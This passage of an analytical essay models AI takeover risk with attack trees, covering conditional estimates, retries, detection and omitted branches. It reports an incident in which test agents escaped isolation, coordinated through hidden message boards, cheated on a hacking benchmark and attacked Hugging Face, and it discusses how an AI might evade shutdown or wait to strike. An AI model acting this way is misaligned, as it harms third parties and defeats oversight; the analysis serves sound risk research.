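Kaufman also defended the method in general. Businesses often estimate what share of people will buy something by multiplying the rates at which people pass each step towards a purchase. He says this works much better than guessing the final rate directly. But businesses can correct their figures by measuring how many customers pass each step, and nobody can do this for takeovers.

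A more recent dispute shows how hard it is to tell whether someone has conditioned properly. In a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog estimated a 2.6% chance of extinction or disempowerment by misaligned AI. He gave a 90% chance that people build superintelligent agents, 30% that ordinary training then fails to align them, 30% that better methods also fail, 40% that people do not shut the AI down after a near miss, and 80% that it can then defeat humanity. He said he had explicitly conditioned on the earlier stages.

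Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, replied that saying so does not make it true, and accused the blogger of all three errors. The charge is plausible for the two stages about alignment. If ordinary training has failed, alignment is probably harder than the blogger expected, so better methods are more likely to fail too. Raising the probability that they fail from 30% to 60% would double his total to 5.2%. He may already have allowed for this in the 30%, but readers can't tell from the figure alone.

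Conditioning on success at earlier stages does not always raise the probability of success at the next, either. One example from the discussion of the dialogue is a team of AI developers that fixes three problems, each only after it has appeared. This record lowers the probability that the team will prevent a fourth problem in advance. Similarly, an AI that escaped because somebody left a door open has shown less skill than one that defeated a guarded system. An analyst needs to imagine how the AI passed the earlier stages, rather than only assume that it did.

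### Long lists

The mirror-image error is to overestimate each route in a long list. Suppose there are twenty independent routes to decisive power, each with a 0.01 chance of working. The chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.99²⁰ = 0.18

An analyst who gives each route 0.05 gets

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

Both 0.01 and 0.05 seem to mean "unlikely", and few people could say which better describes a route they have just heard about.

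As with chains, this error comes from a reluctance to use extreme numbers. The analyst has put the chance that each route stays closed at 0.95 instead of 0.99 and multiplied twenty of those figures together. In Harms's example, humanity has to survive superintelligence every year to survive it for a century. A forecaster who considers 99% a reasonable figure for each year will reach the pessimistic conclusion that humanity has a 63% chance of not lasting the century.

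The other errors in estimating chains also have counterparts in lists. An analyst who lists routes should judge each one on the assumption that the earlier ones have failed. Entering two descriptions of one route separately is a mistake, like including an optional stage in a chain. Kaufman mentions a person who gives a 50% chance to war, 50% to war with Russia and 50% to war with China. These figures are consistent only if war with either country always means war with both. If the two wars were independent, the chance of at least one would be 75%.

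Overestimates from long lists are harder to catch than underestimates from long chains because people rarely write the numbers down. They say there are so many ways for an AI to take power that one is bound to work, as in the second premise of the weakest-link argument. Asking for the probability of each route, and for how many routes could work when the others fail, at least gives a critic something to check.

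In the example tree, a longer list causes limited error in the takeover estimate. If an analyst splits each of the three routes into three variants and gives each variant a probability of 0.15, the chance of decisive power rises from 0.657 to 0.77. The chance of takeover rises only from 3.9% to 4.6%, because the other four stages still have to succeed.

### Asking for conditional probabilities

The most direct remedy is to state the condition in the question. An interviewer can ask, "The AI has escaped and has obtained compute. How likely is it now to evade shutdown?" instead of "How likely is the AI to evade shutdown?" It also helps to have the expert describe how the AI got that far before giving a number.

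*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), from the AI risk management organisation SaferAI, describes a fuller procedure. Experts estimate each quantity separately, discuss their answers as a group and then revise them. For every quantity, they give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between these. This is meant to reduce overconfidence, but experts who give ranges can still make their estimates for every stage too low.

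The procedure includes rules for when to stop dividing a step. Small steps are easier to estimate and to compare with test results, but Murray and colleagues warn that a detailed model will leave out some real pathways that an expert might have allowed for in a broader estimate. Experts may also imagine different mechanisms for each small step, in which case the combined figures don't describe a coherent scenario. The rules exclude steps that are useful to the attacker but not necessary, and steps that could fail only for a reason already counted earlier in the chain. Following them would avoid much of what Yudkowsky objects to.

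To check their reviewers, they altered three of twelve probabilities, along with the written reasons for them, before sending all twelve to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three altered ones. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one person and a field with many past attacks to compare against.

Conditioning on only the preceding stage removes much of the error but not all of it. In the earlier example of an AI of unknown strength, the chance of passing a stage, given success at the one before, is 0.82. Using that figure for the last four stages gives

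0.5 × 0.82⁴ = 0.23

This is much closer to the correct 0.30 than the 0.03 from isolated figures, but it is still too low because it takes only the latest success into account.

### Estimating the total separately

An analyst can also estimate the total probability directly and compare it with the product of the stage estimates. If the direct estimate is 20% and five stages multiply to 5%, the two agree only if the stages are on average about a third more likely than the analyst estimated. The analyst then has to either decide which stage estimates to raise or give up the 20%.

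Carlsmith tried a version of this by compressing the six premises into three, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gives about 5%. He also rewrote the argument as reasons why things would go well. He did not think this did much to rule out bias, because he was used to the six premises and had deliberately made the answers consistent.

A better check came from superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting events. In *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Carlsmith reports the results of a project by the forecasting company Good Judgment. As of May 2023, the superforecasters' median probabilities for the six premises were 80%, 90%, 58%, 25%, 5% and 40%. These multiply to about 0.2%, but their overall estimate was 1%, about five times as high.

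The gap is in the direction Yudkowsky would predict, and the survey had asked participants whether multiplying their answers gave a different result from estimating the total directly. However, the gap does not cleanly measure the fallacy, because the product of a group's median answers need not equal the median of its members' products. The gap also does not show that 1% is closer to the truth. Carlsmith did not change his view much, partly because he had already expected many thoughtful people to give lower figures than his.

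### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows show which variables depend on which others, and each variable has a table of conditional probabilities. To model the AI of unknown strength, an analyst would draw one variable for its strength, with an arrow to each of the five stages. If people see the AI pass the first stage, the estimated chance that the whole plan succeeds rises from 30% to 59% in the network, but only from 3% to 6% in a calculation that treats the stages as independent.

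Work from 2025 and 2026 has begun to apply such networks to AI risk. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine models of cyberattacks by people using AI. Experts judge each step assuming the previous one succeeded, and a computer draws many random samples from the ranges they give to produce a spread of possible totals. Nine human experts made estimates for one model, and language models playing the part of experts also supplied estimates. The language models' probabilities closely followed the humans', but they gave lower figures for quantities such as the number of attackers. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact results for decisions, but hope that publishing the numbers will let experts see exactly where they disagree.

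These models concern human attackers. The SaferAI team intends the method to also cover loss of control, but has tested it mainly on cyberattacks, where estimates can start from past incidents. The method also avoids steps whose outcome would change which path the attacker takes. This keeps the estimates manageable, but an AI attempting a takeover might change its plan often.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) still describes Bayesian networks as underexplored in AI risk management, and says a useful one would need a large set of variables. If each of five yes-or-no variables depends on all the earlier ones, the network needs 31 probabilities, compared with five for a tree of independent steps. Somebody has to supply these probabilities, and *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) warns that an expert may give too much weight to a recent,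 well-publicised failure. Including the dependence between two stages in the network does not correct the estimates of an expert who is too cautious about both.

### Whether decomposition improves forecasts

The clearest experiment on splitting a hard estimate into parts tested estimates of quantities, not probabilities of events. In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) recruited 280 people through a university newspaper and gave them ten problems, such as estimating the number of car accidents in the United States each year. Some people estimated the answer directly, while others estimated several parts, which were then multiplied.

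Decomposition improved estimates for five of the six problems that had very large and uncertain answers. People who estimated the number of accidents directly were typically wrong by a factor of 93, while those who estimated it from its parts were typically wrong by a factor of 1.9. But decomposition made estimates worse for three of the four problems with smaller answers. For the annual number of Argentine immigrants, the typical error rose from a factor of 5 to a factor of 47.

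MacGregor and Armstrong explain that breaking an estimate into parts works when the parts are easier to estimate than the whole and the errors are not all in the same direction. If two parts are each estimated 20% too high, their product is 44% too high. Neither condition clearly holds for AI takeover. The chance that an AI could maintain a power grid unaided is not much easier to judge than the chance of takeover, and someone who overestimates AI's abilities will probably do so at every stage.

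*There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition*, a short online review, found hardly any research on whether multiplying probabilities improves forecasts of yes-or-no events. It quotes a 2006 survey of forecasting research saying that dividing a problem can reduce accuracy if the separate judgements are less familiar than the original one, or if there are so many that people get tired. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay recalls that the best forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, used staged estimates all the time. This suggests that the method is compatible with good forecasting, but not that it caused their success.

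Newer systems can estimate the whole without multiplying the parts. In a method from *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026), one AI forecaster divides a question into up to five subquestions, and others answer them without knowing the original question. The first forecaster then uses their answers as additional evidence for its own estimate. Hiding the original question makes it harder to adjust an answer to suit a preferred conclusion. However, each subquestion then has to state all its conditions, or the answers will be estimates made in isolation, which cause errors in a long chain.

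The review proposes a simple test that would take less than six hours of parallel work. Four forecasters would make 70 forecasts, each randomly assigned to use decomposition or not. The questions would have to resolve soon, so the test could show whether people multiply probabilities well in general, but not how well they judge stages that no AI has ever passed.

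## Retries and re-planning

Most of the totals so far give the AI one try at each step. In practice, an AI that fails to rent computers from one company could ask another, and a failed escape may leave it free to try again the next week. If the AI can make r independent tries at a stage, each with probability p, it needs only one of them to work. The stage is then an OR gate over the tries, and its probability is

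1 − (1 − p)ʳ

With p at 0.5, one retry raises the chance to 0.75 and two raise it to 0.875.

### Keeping progress

Suppose a plan has five stages, each with a 0.5 chance of success. With one try at each stage, the attacker gets through all five 3% of the time. With three tries at each stage, the chance rises to 0.875⁵, or 51%. But if every failure sends the attacker back to the beginning, three tries at the whole plan give only a 1 − (1 − 0.5⁵)³, or 9%, chance of success. The attacker would need 23 tries at the whole plan to reach 51%.

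The number of tries an attacker needs depends on whether they keep the stages they have already completed. Suppose an attack has five stages, each try at a stage succeeds half the time, and the attacker has unlimited tries. An attacker who keeps completed stages needs ten tries on average, two per stage. One who has to return to the first stage after each failure needs 62 on average. Defenders can therefore gain a great deal by undoing an intruder's progress, for example by replacing every password and rebuilding every machine, even if no single step becomes harder.

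Some stages allow no retry. If people find and switch off every copy of the AI, no copy is left to try again. In the example tree, three tries at each of the seven steps would raise the chance of takeover from 3.9% to 54%. If evading shutdown gets only one try and the other six steps still get three, the chance is 28%. However many tries the other steps get, the chance of takeover can't exceed 40%, the chance of evading shutdown in one try.

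### Getting caught

A failed try may also give the attacker away. Let d be the probability that people notice a failed try and end the plan because of it. Each try then has three possible outcomes. It works, with probability p. It fails and ends the plan, with probability (1 − p)d. Otherwise it fails unnoticed, and the attacker is back where it was. With unlimited tries, the chance of eventually passing the stage is

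p / (1 − (1 − p)(1 − d))

For five stages with p at 0.5, this gives:

| Chance that a failure ends the plan (d) | One stage | All five stages |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99% | 95% |
| 0.1 | 91% | 62% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 13% |
| 1 | 50% | 3% |

When p and d are both small, the AI's chance of eventually passing the stage depends almost entirely on the ratio between them, so even a very hard step gives little protection if failures are almost never caught. An AI with a 1% chance per try will pass about half the time if people catch only 1% of its failures. Making the step ten times harder or catching ten times as many failures would each lower this to about 9%.

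The formula leaves out the possibility that people notice a success, not only a failure, and that the defenders strengthen other stages during the time each retry takes. The value of d also has to include the chance that people act on an alarm, because the plan continues if the person on duty decides to do nothing.

### When another try doesn't help

The retry formula assumes that tries are independent, but often the same obstacle blocks all of them. Suppose the defenders give a stage a probability of 0.5 because they don't know whether a door is locked, and the AI can't open a locked door. A hundred tries are then no more likely to succeed than one.

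AI agents' repeated attempts at the same software task can be far from independent. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on repeated runs by 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. If every run had been independent, with a success rate that depended only on the AI and the length of the task, the agent would have always succeeded or always failed in about 60% of the sets of runs. The actual figure was 83%. So an agent that failed a task once would often fail it again.

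The AI of unknown strength from the discussion of correlated defences, for example, is equally likely to be strong or weak. It succeeds at each of five stages with probability 0.9 if it is strong and 0.1 if it is weak. Allowing three tries at each stage raises its overall chance of success from 30% to 50%. A strong AI is then almost certain to succeed, but a weak one still has only about a 1 in 700 chance of getting through all five stages. Further tries help the weak AI slowly, and they don't help at all if it is completely unable to do one of the steps.

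Defenders can also learn from each failure. Suppose they fix whatever the attacker used, so that its chance at a stage halves after each failed try, from 0.5 to 0.25 and then 0.125. With three tries at each of five stages, the attacker then has a 14% chance of completing all five, compared with 51% if its chance stayed at 0.5 on every try. Unlimited tries raise the 14% to only 18%. Hutchins and colleagues' kill-chain method relies on defenders learning in this way. But the attacker learns too, and if it learns faster than the defenders, its later tries are more likely to succeed than its first.

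### Choosing what to try next

An attacker who has failed can also switch to another branch, and the value of the tree depends on how freely it can do so. Research on this began with a 2006 model by Buldas, Willemson and three others, which Kordy and colleagues describe in their survey. The attacker in it is rational, and weighs the gain from success against the cost of the steps, the chance of getting caught and the penalty for it. Jürgenson and Willemson later corrected the calculation and added a second version:

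- In the parallel model, the attacker chooses a set of steps and launches them all at once.
- In the serial model, the attacker puts the steps in order beforehand and works through them, skipping any that earlier results have made pointless.
- In the fully adaptive model, which Buldas and Lenin developed, the attacker chooses the next step after seeing each result, and can repeat a step that failed.

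Suppose an AI can gain decisive power either by recruiting human helpers (0.5 chance of success) and then building a weapon with them (0.6), or by bluffing governments into giving in (0.2). It can make only two or three tries of any kind before people shut it down.

| Attacker | Two tries | Three tries |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel | 30% | 44% |
| Serial | 40% | 44% |
| Fully adaptive | 40% | 62% |

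With two tries, the parallel attacker's best plan is to recruit and build, but the second try is wasted if nobody joins. The serial attacker can bluff instead in that case, so its chance of success is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4.

With three tries, both can attempt everything once, so the serial attacker's only advantage is that it uses fewer tries. The fully adaptive attacker does better because it can use its tries where they help most. If recruitment works, it has two tries at building, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 84%. If recruitment fails, it has two tries left and a 40% chance of success, as before. Its overall chance of success is 0.5 × 0.84 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.62.

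Giving the attacker more freedom never lowers the value of the tree, because the attacker can ignore it. It can also make an attack worthwhile when it otherwise wouldn't be. If each try costs one unit, recruiting and building in parallel costs two units for a 30% chance of success, so the attack is worthwhile only if success is worth more than 6.7 units. An attacker who can stop after a failed recruitment spends 1.5 units on average for the same chance, so success needs to be worth only 5. Even if a defender has shown that no attack is worthwhile in the parallel model, one may still be worthwhile for an attacker with more freedom.

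The bottom-up algorithm can't calculate the 62%, because the best next step depends on how many tries remain and on what has happened elsewhere in the tree. Assuming unlimited tries makes the calculation easier but is rarely realistic. Lenin and Buldas also studied attackers with a limited budget in a 2014 paper, cited in *Attribute Evaluation on Attack Trees with Incomplete Information* (2018). All these models also restrict the attacker to branches already in the tree, but a real attacker may discover others during the attack.

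### The half-life of an AI agent

There is some evidence on how well AI agents recover from failure in long tasks. METR measures an agent's "time horizon", the length of task that it completes half the time. The length is how long the task takes a skilled person, not how long it takes the agent. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation of METR's early results, in which an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute of human work. Its success rate then declines like a radioactive substance, and the time horizon is its half-life. On a task of length t, an agent with half-life h succeeds with probability

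0.5^(t/h)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The model also predicts that an agent will succeed 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long as its half-life. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent at the time, METR had measured a half-life of 59 minutes and an 80% success rate on tasks of 15 minutes, about a quarter as long. Ord considered this close enough to the prediction, given the noise in the data.

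The half-life model describes an AND gate with one try at each step. If a task is a long series of subtasks and any failure is final, we would expect a constant failure rate. Ord took the model's fit as indirect evidence that agents were bad at recovering from earlier mistakes. People seemed to be better at it. They completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, so a constant rate predicts about 6% for twelve-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20% of those.

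*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the METR study that supplied Ord's data, used a sample of 63 transcripts and found that newer agents adapted to their mistakes much more than older ones, which tended to repeat failed actions.

In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate. Gus Hamilton had fitted a curve with one more parameter, k, which allows the failure rate to change during a task:

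0.5^((t/h)^k)

When k is 1, this is the half-life model. When k is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton estimated k at about 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for people. On a task eight times as long as its half-life, an agent would succeed 0.4% of the time under the half-life model and 9% of the time with k at 0.6. A person with the same half-life would succeed 22% of the time. On tasks shorter than the half-life, the order reverses, and the agent is less reliable than the half-life model predicts.

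Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that a falling failure rate across many tasks can't establish that an AI becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a plan, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard, and an agent gets through each hour of an easy task with probability 0.9 and each hour of a hard one with probability 0.1. It fails 50% of all the tasks in the first hour, but only 18% of the remaining tasks in the second. The agent's failure rate on each task stays the same, but the overall rate falls because most of the hard tasks failed in the first hour.

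To separate the two explanations, Zhao compared how often one run at a task succeeds with how often two runs at the same task both succeed. This gave no clear evidence, for any model, that the failure rate falls as a task goes on. The rate seemed to rise for the five most capable models in METR's older data, which would fit errors that build on one another. In the newer data, the result depended on whether METR had timed people on the tasks or used estimated times. Zhao lists several assumptions that can't be checked with the data, including that repeated runs of a task are independent once its difficulty is fixed.

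Human working time is also an imperfect measure of difficulty for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI systems, though a constant failure rate per minute would make the longer tasks much harder. Analysts should therefore be wary of using a half-life from one set of software tasks to predict how an AI would do on a plan lasting months. None of these data sets contains a task in which somebody was trying to stop the agent.

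### Longer attempts and more of them

An agent with a larger token budget can retry more times within a single attempt. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports tests in which the institute and the security company Irregular gave agents much larger budgets than usual for hacking tasks. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same amount to the success rate.

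Older models gained little from extra budget because they lost track of what they had done and recovered badly from failures. Models released around November 2025 could use the extra budget, which was also cheap, at about $10 for an average attempt. But lengthening attempts had diminishing value, since in some runs the agent had already made a fatal mistake or met a problem it could not solve. AISI notes that METR's results on software tasks suggest the same gains may not appear everywhere.

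The tests most like an attack tree's AND gate are simulated networks in which an agent must complete a sequence of steps. One of AISI's networks has 32 steps. With a budget of 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, released in 2024, to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. AISI found that raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. It later reported that a version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 6 of 10 attempts.

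If all 32 steps were independent and equally hard, a 60% success rate would require the agent to pass each one 98.4% of the time. An agent that can retry steps can reach that per-step rate even if its first tries are much less reliable.

Starting again from the first step also helps, though less. In tests by the US standards agency NIST on the same network, the Chinese model Kimi K3 completed the sequence in 1 of 10 attempts and reached step 17 on average. Ten independent attempts at that rate would include at least one success about 65% of the time. AISI's network had no active defenders, so results on it correspond to a d of 0 and show how much retries help when a failed attempt only uses up tokens.

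### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI spent days trying to cheat on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, while people responded to parts of what they did. The agents were meant to be isolated from the internet and from each other, but they got out and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Most ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. They were not trying to take power, and OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure their full ability.

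Retrying could not get the agents past some of the test's tasks. OpenAI found 198 tasks, out of 898, that no model had ever solved despite many attempts, and some were probably impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the incident. Agents that could not solve a task switched to looking for a way around it, which led them to other companies' systems.

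In May, agents in training started leaving each other messages on an internal OpenAI system, which became an unauthorised message board. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that a team inside the company saw some of this in late May. On 27 June a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the system. OpenAI took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and rebuilt it, which also erased the message board. The people leading the response did not yet know how much the board mattered, and the tests resumed on 7 July.

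OpenAI erased the messages, but by the next day new agents had built new boards by a different method. The research model had learned during training to look for ways to communicate, and its weights were unchanged. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the main board and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

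The board let agents keep progress after a run ended. The agent that started it passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and far more budget left, and the newcomer later coordinated hundreds of others. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances on the test because the results would help the rest. All the agents could therefore learn from one agent's failure, so their tries were not independent, unlike those in the retry formula.

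The attack slowed when agents stopped running. Early on 12 July, many of them stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that METR's analysis identified as the main coordinators. METR doesn't know why. Activity fell sharply, and on 13 July Hugging Face shut out the rest. Some of these mistook the loss of access for a technical fault and waited for it to pass.

But other agents continued to attack OpenAI's own systems until 19 July. That day, a different research model in a separate test run found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access without having to repeat their work. An alert the same day led OpenAI to stop the tests and, on 20 July, to connect the activity with the attack on Hugging Face.

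METR's account is limited because its investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which set the scope and could remove confidential details. The records were also so long that AI agents, which were often unreliable, did much of the reading. However, the two accounts agree on the main sequence of events. In the formula, d was low in June because people noticed a problem but let the run continue. They stopped it in early July but restarted it with the same model two days later.

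The agents were persistent but showed poor judgement, spending days on attacks that gained them nothing. They already had answers that would have passed OpenAI's version of the test, but wrongly believed that it would also check how they had obtained them. An AI that persists like this is more likely to be noticed than one that stops when further attacks are pointless.

### Whether a first failure would prevent a second

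OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot", and many people hope that a failed takeover attempt would also be one, alarming humanity enough to prevent another. We can use the detection formula to estimate how much this matters if we let p be the chance that a whole attempt succeeds and d the chance that a failed attempt is the last. If p is 3.9%, as in the example tree, the chance that some attempt eventually succeeds is 4.4% when d is 0.9, 7.6% when d is 0.5, and 29% when d is 0.1. These figures assume that every attempt has the same chance of success. A later AI would probably be more capable, but it would also face people who had seen the first attempt.

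The response to the July attack somewhat supports the hopeful view. After OpenAI understood what had happened, it shut down every model in the same family, locked away the weights and delayed training its most advanced models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports stricter controls and a system that alerts a member of staff to serious problems within minutes on any day of the week. The companies did this even though the agents were only trying to get a better test score. An open attempt to seize power would frighten far more people. Copies of a model also share the same weights, so evidence against one copy is a reason to withdraw them all.

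The weeks before the attack support the opposite view. OpenAI had signs of trouble in May, June and early July, and each time the activity resumed or never stopped. The people who saw the signs did not understand them, or did not tell those who could have acted on them. Many failed takeover attempts would be just as easy to misread. A failed escape looks like an ordinary security fault, which a developer can fix before carrying on. A failed bid for decisive power would be unmistakable, but by then the AI would have escaped, obtained compute and survived a search, so stopping it for good would be much harder.

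People may also get few warnings to learn from. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that this warning "might be the last one we get". An AI with better judgement than the July agents would see that a failed attempt could prevent it from ever trying again, and might wait until it was confident of winning. But in Sotala's scenario of many weak AIs, each attacks early because it expects a stronger rival. Such attacks would warn people, but would also do terrible harm.

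If a developer recognised a failed takeover attempt for what it was, it would probably shut down the model that made it. The failure is much less likely to prevent an attempt by a different model. OpenAI expects that many other companies' models, including some with downloadable weights, will soon be as capable as those that attacked Hugging Face. To prevent a second attempt by any of these models, every developer would have to act on a warning that only one developer had received first-hand.

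## Branches missing from the tree

An attack tree can contain only the attacks its creators thought of. Omitting a branch has the same effect as giving it a probability of 0, and the mistake doesn't show up in the arithmetic. How much it matters depends on where the branch belongs in the tree.

### Where the omission is

Suppose the tree omits a fourth route to decisive power that works with probability 0.5, independently of the others. That is a higher probability than any of the three listed routes has. The AI's chance of decisive power rises from 0.657 to 0.829, but its chance of takeover rises only from 3.9% to 5.0%, because it still has to pass the other four stages.

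An unlisted plan that bypasses every stage does far more damage. If it works with probability 0.2, the chance of takeover is

1 − (1 − 0.039) × (1 − 0.2) = 0.23

People can also overlook something the AI needs. If every plan also required the AI to hold off rival AIs, and it had a 0.5 chance of doing so, the total probability would fall by half.

| What is missing from the example tree | Probability of takeover |
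|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.9% |
| A fourth route to decisive power (0.5) | 5.0% |
| A second way to evade shutdown (0.5) | 6.9% |
| A shortcut past both escape and compute (0.5) | 8.5% |
| One more way past each of the five stages (0.5 each) | 26% |
| A plan that bypasses the whole tree (0.2) | 23% |
| A plan that bypasses the whole tree (0.5) | 52% |
| A further requirement (0.5) | 2.0% |

Adding one way past a single stage makes takeover modestly more likely, but adding one at every stage makes it more than six times as likely, because the increases multiply. An analyst who misses one branch at each stage can therefore underestimate the risk as much as one who misses a complete plan.

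The two kinds of omission probably come from different people. Someone writing a takeover story can easily forget the routine work the AI would have to do between the dramatic scenes, while someone who designed the defences is more likely to forget the ways round them.

### The car that would not start

People shown a tree with missing branches tend not to notice how much is missing. In *Facts vs. Fears* (1980), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein describe experiments on this that they published in 1978. They used a fault tree of reasons a car might fail to start, with six main branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition, engine and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems".

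Ninety-three students saw the full tree. Another 29 saw a pruned tree without the starting system, ignition and mischief branches, and 26 saw one without the battery, fuel system and engine branches. Each student estimated how many of every 100 starting failures came from each branch they saw. The instructions included a warning that the named branches probably did not cover every cause.

Students who saw the full tree attributed 39% of failures to the three branches missing from the first pruned tree, and 7.8% to "all other problems". Students who saw that pruned tree should therefore have attributed about 47% to "all other problems", but they attributed only 14%.

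| Who saw a pruned tree | Missing branches | Share given to "all other problems" | Share it should have had |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | starting system, ignition, mischief | 14% | 47% |
| 26 students | battery, fuel system, engine | 23% | 61% |
| 16 mechanics | starting system, ignition, mischief | 22% | 44% |

In the first group, only about a sixth of the missing weight moved to "all other problems". The rest went to the branches the students could see. The battery's share, for example, rose from 26% to 43%.

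The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average, and Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive as lay people. That seems a little harsh, because they moved about 40% of the missing weight to the right place, measured against the answers of 13 mechanics who saw the full tree. However, the groups were too small to show reliably how much experience helps.

In a second study, people who saw a pruned tree also gave a lower overall chance that a car would fail to start. A sparse takeover tree could likewise lead readers to judge takeover less likely, and the experiments suggest that adding a box marked "other" would do little to correct this.

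People may give too much weight to vivid branches, such as routes to power that would make a good film. Slovic and colleagues similarly found that people judged murder about as common a cause of death as strokes, which killed about 11 times as many people.

### Why the missing weight goes astray

Psychologists have disagreed about the cause. The original explanation was that people judge something to be common if examples come to mind easily, and faults missing from the tree do not come to mind easily (availability). Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested this against two other explanations. One was that people are unsure which faults belong in which branch (ambiguity). The other was that people may assume whoever drew the tree included the main causes (credibility).

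*Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (2005) offers another explanation, that people start by giving every listed possibility an equal share and then adjust too little. An equal share is 14% with seven branches and 25% with four. In the paper's five studies, the bias was weaker in people who knew more about the subject, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed it.

A pull towards equal shares cannot fully explain the car experiments. It would have lowered estimates for "all other problems" from the correct figure to no less than 25%, the equal share, but all three groups with pruned trees gave estimates below 25%.

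The pull seems to be real but smaller than the early studies suggested. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated four related studies with 603 Americans. The questions included whether Sunday will be the hottest day of next week, which can be worded to suggest either two possibilities (it will or it won't) or seven, one for each day. The wording affected answers in most of the tests, though less strongly than in the early studies, and the effect was inconsistent in the others.

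*Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000) found that people who had to think of more causes of failure gave less weight to "all other problems" than people who had to think of fewer. Thinking of many causes was hard, and people seem to have taken the difficulty as a sign that few remained. The effect appeared mainly in people who knew little about the subject. A team that brainstorms takeover routes until it runs out of ideas may make the same mistake, especially since nobody has much experience of takeovers.

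### Completeness in nuclear safety

Nuclear risk analysts use the term "completeness uncertainty" for doubt about what a model leaves out. They distinguish it from doubt about the model's numbers and doubt about whether the model describes each part correctly.

Analysts leave some branches out deliberately. They may leave earthquakes to a separate study, for example, and can usually put a rough upper limit on how much risk earthquakes would add. No such limit exists for accidents that nobody has imagined. Engineers deal with those mainly through safety margins and extra layers of protection, which they include even where the model shows no need for them.

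A fire at Browns Ferry, a nuclear plant in Alabama, damaged all five of a reactor's emergency cooling systems because their control cables ran close together. In a fault tree, an AND gate would join the failures of the five systems, and the probability of losing all five would be tiny if the failures were independent. The fire belongs on a branch above that gate because it can cause all five failures at once.

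Slovic and colleagues list this among several ways in which experts overlook paths to disaster. Experts can also forget what human operators might do, as at Three Mile Island, or fail to see how a system works as a whole. For example, the designers of the DC-10 airliner did not realise that a loss of pressure in the cargo hold would destroy vital controls.

Experts are also too sure of the numbers they do include. When people give a range that they are 98% certain contains the true value, the value falls outside it 20% to 50% of the time. The US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 set its ranges by a similar procedure. Three years later, a review committee wrote, "we are certain that the error bands are understated", but said it could not tell by how much.

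### When the argument itself is flawed

A calculation can go wrong in more ways than by missing a branch. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a risk report gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the assumption that its argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

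Suppose a report calculates a risk of one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and that if it is, the chance of catastrophe is also one in a thousand. The possibility of a flaw then adds a risk of one in a million, which makes the total about a thousand times what the report calculated. If the catastrophe did happen, a mistake in the report would be a much more likely explanation than extraordinary bad luck.

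A one in a thousand chance of a flaw is not a pessimistic assumption. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. Longer arguments have more chances for error. One analysis of whether a particle accelerator could produce matter that would consume the Earth took about 30 steps to put the annual risk below two in a billion. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3%.

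The adjustment matters most when the calculated risk is very small. Suppose the example tree has a 10% chance of being badly wrong, and the chance of takeover is 20% if it is. The total rises from 3.9% to

0.9 × 0.039 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.055

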